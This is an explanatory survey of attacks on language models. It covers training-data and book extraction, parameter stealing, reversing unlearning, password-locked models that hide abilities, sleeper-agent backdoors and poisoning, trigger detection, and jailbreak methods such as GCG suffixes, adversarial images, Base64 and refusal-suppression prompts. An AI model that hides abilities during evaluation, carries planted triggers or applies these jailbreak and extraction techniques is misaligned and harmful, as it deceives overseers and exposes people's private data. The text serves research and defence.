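Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, suspected that the attack had recovered far more than anyone could check. They repeated it on nine open models whose training data was public. They prompted each model with five-token strings from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and automatically searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Depending on the model, 0.16% to 1.44% of the output tokens belonged to such matches, which contained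 about 365,000 to 2.9 million different 50-token sequences.

When a model's training data was secret, researchers compared its outputs with nine terabytes of web text from public collections. GPT-2 alone now yielded 165,628 different memorised sequences. Earlier models had seemed safe mostly because it was hard to recognise when an attack had succeeded.

ChatGPT still looked safe, because its chat format stops a user from just having it continue a piece of text, and only 0.02% of its output tokens matched the web collection, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model without chat training. Nasr and colleagues then found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat certain single words indefinitely, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest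 over 4,000 characters. They labelled 15,000 of the outputs, and 16.9% contained memorised personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses.

It is uncertain why repetition had this effect. Nasr and colleagues suspect that repetition resembles the special marker that separates documents in training, after which the model learns to ignore everything earlier and start a new text. Their measurements on LLaMA, an open model from Meta, support this idea because repeated words came to resemble the marker inside the network. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They reported it to OpenAI in August 2023 and gave the company 90 days before publishing.

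In a follow-up test that is more relevant to current models, the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages it had leaked and asked for the next 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while the related model without chat training completed 75%. Chat training had made the memorised text hard to extract but had not removed it, so an auditor using ordinary prompts would have missed most of the leak.

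Nasr and colleagues also returned to membership inference to make extraction practical for an attacker without a copy of the web to search. They scored each output by comparing the probability the model assigned to it with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text with an unusually high probability for its complexity was more likely to be memorised.

Extraction can also target a particular work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The attacker first gives the model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and asks it to continue. If the continuation is close enough to the original, the attacker repeatedly asks for more text. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request directly, whereas Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak. The procedure doesn't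 always succeed, but when it does, it may harm an author or publisher who has never used the model.

### Model parameters

An attacker may also want the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered exact information about the weights of commercial models by querying them and doing linear algebra on the answers.

A language model finishes each step by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes the scores like this:

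*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *g*(*p*) is a list of *h* numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt *p*, and *z* is the list of *l* scores, one per token. *W* is a matrix with *l* rows and *h* columns. The model's hidden dimension, or width, is *h*, which is much smaller than the vocabulary size *l*. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

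The scores therefore can't vary freely. For example, if a model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and *W* has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt. All possible outputs lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, so someone who collects a few of them can see that the hidden dimension is 2.

The same reasoning applies to LLaMA, whose lists of 32,000 scores all lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The attacker sends more than 4,096 random prompts and stacks the resulting lists into a matrix. After the first 4,096, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists, known as the rank of the matrix, equals the model's hidden dimension.

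Computers round their numbers, so real answers are never perfectly dependent. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction, and looked for where they drop sharply. This gave an estimated width of 2,047 for an open model whose true width is 2,048, and the correct width, 8,192, for the largest LLaMA. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

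The same calculation recovers *W*, except for an unknown *h* by *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

Commercial services didn't show all the scores. OpenAI's service reported log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could raise a token's score enough to put it in the reported list, read its log probability and work out the original score. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovered all the scores.

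Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, cost less than $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction of the layers in advance. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

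The attack recovers only a small part of a model. For the smallest LLaMA, *W* would hold about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model's total. But a model's width is a clue to its overall size, which companies often keep secret. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes slightly altering the scores so that their rank no longer reveals the width. The alterations must be small enough to leave the model useful. Making the model more resistant to adversarial examples would not help, since this attacker wants accurate scores.

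### Suppressed behaviour

ChatGPT retained memorised text after its chat training, and a model can likewise retain dangerous knowledge after safety training. An attacker can extract that knowledge with a jailbreak prompt or, if they can change the model's weights, by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on examples they choose).

Fine-tuning would make no sense as an attack on an image classifier because, as Rando and colleagues note, an attacker allowed to retrain the classifier could simply train it to be wrong, which would prove nothing. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model wants knowledge already in its weights and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else. So the defender has to protect the model against changes to its weights as well as its input.

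Developers have tried to counter this threat with unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that had never seen the material. Retraining from scratch without that material would achieve this but costs far too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training on one 7-billion-parameter model. One method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations when a hazardous topic comes up. The other, NPO, trains the model away from correct answers about such topics. They tested hazardous knowledge with 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, on which guessing scores 25%. They took the option the model gave the highest probability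 as its answer, even if the model would have refused to answer. The untreated model scored 64.4%.

| Accuracy on hazardous biology | No attack | Fine-tuned on 10 harmless examples | Internal direction removed | Text prefix found by automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

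The fine-tuning result is the most informative. The ten examples came from a set that excluded the hazardous material, so they can't have taught the model the answers. The knowledge must have stayed in the weights, with the treatment mainly blocking access to it. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

Łucki and colleagues got the results in the third column by comparing the activations of the treated and original models, finding the direction in which they differed, and removing that direction while the model ran. The results in the last column required no change to the model, although the researchers needed its weights to find the prefix. RMU's designers had promised protection only against attackers without the weights, and had reported that fine-tuning could undo it.

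*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) reviewed further studies and found the same weakness. According to the paper, methods designed to withstand later fine-tuning exist, but they seriously reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks.

It's often unclear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught a new one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Any quick recovery had to come from what the model already knew.

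In tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, including some hidden behind a different password.

Demonstrations from a weaker model raised the stronger model's performance above the weaker model's level, but did not restore the stronger model's full hidden ability. On the task of explaining errors in code, even good reference answers left performance well below the hidden level. Without good demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues still recovered most of the ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards better attempts, when they could score the model's attempts and its starting attempts were good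 enough.

Tests for hidden abilities are meant for developers and auditors, who need to know whether a model could do something dangerous before its release. A model that hides an ability during an evaluation could pass as safe. Fine-tuning may expose the ability, but is less reliable when the ability exceeds what any human can demonstrate.

### Planted behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when a trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in image networks. The paper considers users who pay another company to train a network or who download a finished one. The user tests the network on private pictures and accepts it if it's accurate enough, so a malicious trainer needs a network that passes this test and also gives the trainer's chosen output whenever the trigger appears.

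Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a neural network by adding pictures that contained a trigger, with false labels, to its training set. In one experiment the trigger was a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and the network learned to classify stop signs with the note as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. They then retrained a backdoored network on Swedish road signs, as a customer might. The backdoor partly survived, and the trigger cut accuracy by an average of 25%.

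Adversarial examples exploit flaws in a network trained without tampering, so the attacker has to search for an input that works. A backdoor attacker instead chooses a trigger and gets the network to learn it during training. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, because neural networks are supposed to recognise features and respond to them.

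In language models, a trigger can set off much more than a wrong label. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that behaved normally when the year was 2023 and followed a hidden, dangerous policy when it was 2024. The backdoors in their models survived several kinds of safety training, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. The researchers were interested in sabotage, but they also used the planted behaviour as a stand-in for deceptive behaviour that a model might develop without any attacker.

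They had full control over training. An outsider doesn't, but can put documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them. Earlier studies assumed that this attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, so larger models, which train on more data, seemed safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.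 The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

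These results don't show that someone who poisons 250 web pages can control a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones might need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that follows. Hubinger and colleagues had shown that backdoors can survive safety training, but they planted theirs after the first stage, so neither study covers the whole route from a poisoned web page to a finished assistant.

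Because poisoning moves the attack to training time, the attacker must act without seeing the model's weights or outputs and choose a trigger that will still be useful months later. The developer acts second and can inspect both the data and the trained model, but doesn't know what to look for.

### Detecting triggers

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to include the trigger by chance. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for three signs of one. First, when a trigger is present, a backdoored model tends to focus on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far less varied. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a tester can get them to leak fragments that contain the trigger. Third, an incomplete or damaged version of the trigger often works too. The scanner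 extracts memorised training data, a technique normally used in attacks, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by these signs.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed backdoor response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code in varied ways. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the weights, so customers can't use it on a model whose weights a company keeps private.

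Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking but different triggers on their models, and the backdoors mostly stayed inactive, so triggers aren't always as loose as Microsoft's third sign suggests. An attacker could also deliberately train a model not to respond to near matches.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a method that can still find clues in such cases. On an open copy of a sleeper agent, the method's top results were a group of prompts about deployment. The true trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars, and none of the listed prompts set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A human investigator would then have to work out the exact trigger.

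It may be easier to detect when a backdoor activates. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probes worked even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives their AUC as above 0.99. These were controlled experiments on models with known backdoors, and an attacker who expected a probe might be able to train the model to evade it.

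A defender who can recognise a trigger can't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the switch. Other features, in the main stream of activations between the model's layers, could suppress it.

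## The view that jailbreaks are adversarial examples in a new form

Several researchers who built their careers attacking image classifiers now attack language models, and regard both kinds of attack as one problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) calls jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that the field had studied for a decade. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers altered images in its first part and jailbreaks in its last.

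Supporters of this view argue that jailbreaks exploit a weakness of neural networks in general. Training makes a network behave well on inputs that resemble its training data, but an attacker can search for the inputs on which it behaves worst. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, for any trained network and any chosen behaviour, one can almost always construct an input that causes the behaviour. By then researchers had found such inputs for networks that process pictures, sound and text. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Gray Swan, a security company that Andy Zou and Zico Kolter helped to found, adds that chatbots use the same types of architecture as networks already known to be vulnerable.

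Safety training changes how a model responds to the kinds of requests its developers anticipated, but it doesn't guarantee safe behavior on the worst possible input. On this view, inputs that cause unsafe behavior still exist after training and are hard to find only because text is made of discrete tokens. If so, attack methods that work on images should also work on text once adapted to tokens.

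### Early attacks on text

Researchers who first tried to make adversarial examples out of text had a problem that image researchers did not, because replacing even one word can change what a text means. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review reverses its meaning, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by adding a sentence and leaving the original text unchanged. The systems they attacked answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few of its words. A program changed the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, made up an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar. If the paragraph is about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question asks which city he moved to in 1880, the added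 sentence might be that someone called Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, which doesn't change the correct answer, Prague.

Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. On four of the systems, Jia and Liang also tried ten-word strings of gibberish, which a program chose by querying the system repeatedly, and the average score fell to 6.7%. People who read paragraphs with a randomly chosen distracting sentence lost only 3.4 points.

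Jia and Liang thought the reading systems were failing in the opposite way to image classifiers, which are oversensitive to changes that mean nothing. The reading systems were "overstable", so they treated a sentence about Tadakatsu in 1881 as though it were about Tesla in 1880. "Adversarial example" therefore already covered two different failures in 2017, which makes it harder to argue that they come from a single weakness.

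Gradients came to text the same year. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Such a network represents each letter as a list of zeros with a single one, whose place in the list shows which letter it is. The gradient has an entry for every place in the list, including those of letters that the text doesn't contain. This gives an estimate for any swap:

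change in loss from replacing *a* with *b* ≈ (gradient entry for *b*) − (gradient entry for *a*)

One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap and rank them, whereas testing each swap would take a separate run. The estimates are rough because the gradient is only accurate for tiny changes, and replacing a letter is a large change.

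HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong labels to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label for a report on the centenary of Soweto from world news to science and technology. Human readers' accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Adversarial training helped somewhat, as it does for images, cutting the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words in film reviews, allowing only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, they succeeded on just 2% of the reviews.

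Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to search for a few tokens that would work in front of any input. They called these tokens triggers, though nobody had planted them as in a backdoor. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. For pairs where it does, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three models, including one not used in the search. The cause was fairly clear, since the most effective words nearly always appeared in the training data in sentences that contradicted the first.

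Wallace and colleagues also attacked the smallest version of GPT-2, which writes text instead of choosing labels. A nonsensical trigger of six tokens made it produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked about as well on a version three times the size. The attack was already close to a jailbreak, except that GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

In 2020 Taylor Shin and colleagues refined this method with AutoPrompt, which used the gradient only to shortlist swaps and then ran the model on each of them. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second refinement, ARCA, which searches for a prompt and an output at the same time. A developer could use it to find a harmless-looking prompt that starts with a celebrity's name and leads to an insult, or a French prompt that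 the model continues in English. ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens, because an estimate made at one token is less accurate for tokens far from it. Many of the prompts that Jones and colleagues found on GPT-2 caused similar failures on the much larger GPT-3.

### Text attacks on chat models

By mid-2023 the obvious test was to try these methods on a model with safety training. Carlini and colleagues used ARCA and GBDA, another gradient method, to try to make each of three open models produce a chosen toxic phrase. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after an ordinary question. Jones and colleagues had let the attacker control the text right up to the model's reply, but Carlini and colleagues did not, because a chatbot always inserts its own marker just before the reply. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

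| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no chat or safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, chat training only | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned to avoid harmful output | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna may have looked safe because its training had made it robust, or because the attacks were too weak to test its robustness. The LLaMA results already suggested that the attacks were weak, since LLaMA had no safety training but resisted text placed before the question at least as well as Vicuna did.

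Carlini and colleagues settled the question for GPT-2 with tests whose solutions they knew in advance. They took short pieces of Wikipedia text and recorded how GPT-2 continued each one after up to a million different openings. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the opening left one unclosed. They then picked continuations with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether the attacks could find any opening that would produce them.

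Brute force had shown that every test had a solution. ARCA found one in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed on more than two thirds of the tests. So when an attack of this kind fails, the model may still be vulnerable. Brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute, though, and the tests did not show whether Vicuna had any such inputs.

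### Images that steer language models

Carlini and colleagues found better evidence about Vicuna by using pictures. A multimodal model accepts both pictures and text. One network, the vision encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another converts those numbers into embeddings like those the language model uses for tokens. Every step has a gradient, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the model's reply.

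They used projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues had built into adversarial training, and changed almost nothing except the goal. They aimed to make the model begin its reply with a chosen harmful phrase, rather than output a wrong label. Each attack started from an image of random noise and ran for at most 500 steps.

The attack succeeded every time on all four systems. The average distortion, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of Mini GPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. Such an attack doesn't need to be subtle, but the small distortions show that it took little effort. In one demonstration, the user asked for a vile letter to a neighbour. The model wrote a polite complaint, but when given an altered picture it wrote a page of abuse.

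Mini GPT-4 contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna, the same model that had resisted the text attacks. Vicuna's safety training had evidently not removed the harmful behaviour, and some embeddings could still bring it out. Schwinn and colleagues later showed the same for Llama 2 by altering token embeddings directly. Nobody yet knew whether any real string of tokens would have the same effect, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would find one.

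Their image attack needs the weights of the whole system. The attack in *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) needs only those of the vision encoder, the part that processes images. Many developers use a public encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, without changing it, so an attacker can download the same one. Shayegani and colleagues altered an innocent-looking picture until CLIP represented it with nearly the same numbers as a picture of something forbidden, which took 10 to 15 minutes on one rented graphics processor. They then gave the picture to the full model with a vague request for instructions on making "these". The text contained nothing to refuse, and the model took the subject from the picture.

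This may be the best example supporting the view that jailbreaks are adversarial examples. The encoder mistakes one picture for another, as a classifier does, and this produces a jailbreak.

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, showed that the weakness persisted in somewhat newer models. For each of four small open models, they built one picture meant to work with any request. With pictures trained on many different ways of agreeing to a request, 65% to 93% of replies to a set of harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 2% to 19% without an attack. Pictures trained on one fixed phrase reached only 20.5% to 48.3%, and on two of the models they did worse than starting the reply with that phrase. A picture built on three of the models also had some effect on the fourth, but that model had the weakest safety training.

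### The greedy coordinate gradient attack

The better text attack appeared in July 2023, a month after the conjecture. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023), whose co-authors included Carlini and Kolter, introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Given a harmful request, GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added after the request, that makes the model start its reply by agreeing.

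The attack minimises this loss:

*L* = −log *p*(*t* | request + suffix)

Here *t* is the opening that the attacker wants, and *p* is the probability that the model produces it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss, using natural logarithms, is about 7.1. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.9. As in this example, most of the loss typically comes from the start of the opening.

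Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a target that spelled out one of them would be useless for the next request. They also relied on models' tendency to continue as they have begun. A single agreeable word would not have been enough as a target, because a suffix could produce it by cancelling the request and asking for a joke. The target opening therefore agrees to the request and repeats it.

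The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at each of the 20 positions, as HotFlip does, and list the 256 replacement tokens that look best at each.
2. Pick 512 of these single-token swaps at random.
3. Run the model on all 512 resulting suffixes and keep the one with the lowest loss.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 640,000 single-token swaps are possible at each step. The attack uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of those on the model. Because of this testing, the gradient can be rough as long as it gets some good swaps onto the list.

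The standard run has 500 steps with 512 evaluations of the model each, so finding one 20-token suffix takes 256,000 evaluations. The white-box attack that Mądry and colleagues used to test their image network took 20 steps per picture. If language models have the same weakness as image classifiers, exploiting it through text takes far more computation.

The only important difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt chooses a single position before each step and tries swaps only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. When the goal was to make Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat version output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded for 57% of strings and AutoPrompt for 3%.

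Zou and colleagues also built universal suffixes by minimizing the total loss over 25 requests. They started with one request and added the next only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, a single suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* later reported that even a suffix built for one request on one model tends to work on others.

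Nearly all the parts of this attack had existed since 2020. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody put them together sooner because researchers were still thinking about text classifiers, where an attack had to preserve the meaning of the original text and a string of junk proved nothing. Attacks on chatbots don't have to preserve meaning, because developers don't want harmful answers to any prompt. By this reasoning, a jailbreak is a cleaner case of an adversarial example than most earlier attacks on text.

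### The original transfer results

GCG attracted wide attention because its suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers built three suffixes on open models, Vicuna and the similar Guanaco, and joined the three to make a fourth. They tested the suffixes with 388 harmful requests, and the table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

| Model (2023 version) | Request alone | Best single 20-token suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
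|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Elsewhere in their paper, Zou and colleagues give a slightly higher 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These results are historical, because the researchers told the companies about the attack before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. The success rates for PaLM-2 also count the best of eight replies to each prompt.

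Scoring is another reason for caution. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, sometimes using human judgement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed their method using a simple word search, which counted any reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a success. This test would count gibberish as a success and reject a fully harmful answer that contained the word "illegal", which is also on the list of phrases.

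Even so, someone who had studied image classifiers would have expected the suffix to transfer, and would have expected the transfer to weaken as it did. Success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the search, then fell as the suffix overfitted to the models it was built on. The near-failure on Claude 2 is evidence against the parallel with image classifiers. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that newer models seemed harder to attack, but thought comparing the models this way might be misleading, partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's.

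They warned that if attacks on language models follow the same course as attacks on image systems, correcting a model after it has learned to produce harmful text may never be enough. Developers of image systems hardly ever use the best defences, which are slow, reduce ordinary accuracy and usually protect against only a narrow class of attack.

### Jailbreaks that people write by hand

The main objection is that the jailbreaks most users know did not come from an automated search. People wrote the "Do Anything Now" prompts in ordinary English, without gradients or access to the model's weights. Algorithms usually compute image perturbations, because a person could not practically work out by hand which of 150,000 pixel values to change. A reader can also see what a role-play prompt is meant to do, whereas the typical image perturbation looks like noise.

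Carlini and colleagues drew this distinction when they called their own inputs adversarial because a program had optimised them for a harmful result, and contrasted them with "social-engineering" attacks that trick a model into playing a role. But in the same paper they describe an ordinary jailbreak as the use of "an adversarial example (a maliciously designed prompt)". The field has never fully agreed on whether the term refers to how an input is made or what it is meant to do.

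Defenders of the view can reply that adversarial examples have usually been defined by their purpose. Ebrahimi and colleagues defined them in 2017 as inputs "maliciously designed to cause poor performance", which covers inputs found by any method. Spammers were misspelling words by hand years before anyone computed a gradient against a filter. Jia and Liang used hand-written rules and paid workers, and one version of their attack never queried the target system. That version still cut one leading system's score from 80.0% to 46.9%, and researchers readily called the result an adversarial example.

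The line between searched-for and hand-written attacks has also become less clear. Some GCG suffixes contain fragments of readable instructions, including a rough instruction to restate the request and begin by agreeing. People had already been using that trick by hand, and the search found it starting from a meaningless string. PAIR, which Robey describes, uses one language model to write and revise jailbreaks for another. Its prompts are ordinary prose, but they come from an automated search that takes 34 seconds and costs about $0.03 on average. GCG needs specialised hardware and usually far more time.

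An attack can also combine automated search with human effort. When GCG suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Counting only the suffix as adversarial would mean treating the rewording separately, although both were part of the same attack.

The reply is a convincing argument for classifying jailbreaks as adversarial examples, in the sense that most researchers have used the term. But it gives up part of the original claim, which was that neural networks share one weakness. A common purpose can't establish that, because two inputs can serve the same purpose and succeed for different reasons. The image attacks on Vicuna and the success of GCG are much better evidence for a shared weakness. They show that a method developed for classifiers can find the inputs that safety training missed,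 though not that a role-play prompt works in the same way.

Nasr and colleagues state the view most strongly, but they no longer base it on gradients. They consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other kinds of search, and they note that skilled people routinely do better than the automated methods. They think attackers still work as they did in the image research, by studying the defence and changing the input until something works.

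## The view that the cause lies in how models are trained

The way chatbots are trained is a simpler explanation for why role-play jailbreaks work than a weakness shared by all neural networks. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a request to play a character is an instruction. They also train chatbots to refuse some requests, but this safety training uses less data, and the data is less varied. If the two kinds of training conflict, or if safety training never covered a certain kind of input, the model may comply with a request it was meant to refuse.

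An image classifier under attack gives a wrong answer, while a jailbroken chatbot often gives a good one, using abilities it was supposed to withhold. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) drew this distinction in *Jailbroken*. They thought knowing how developers train a model should help predict which prompts will jailbreak it.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. One such prompt asks the model to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing. Training rewards the model for following harmless-looking instructions, and a refusal would be unlikely to follow an agreeable opening. Another prompt forbids the words that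 refusals usually contain.

The second failure, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's first stage of training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training. For example, a large model learns Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If its safety training included no harmful requests in Base64, the model may understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

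The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The attacker could only type messages. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any reply that addressed the harmful request as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
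|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: ask for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Forbid the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Control: reverse those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

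The same combination did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed it, succeeding on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

The best evidence for competing objectives is that the control prompts mostly failed, though they look much like the attacks, because they don't set instruction-following against refusal. The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a harmful answer to only 3% of the Base64 requests. It couldn't read Base64 well enough, so 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read Base64, so its greater ability created a new weakness.

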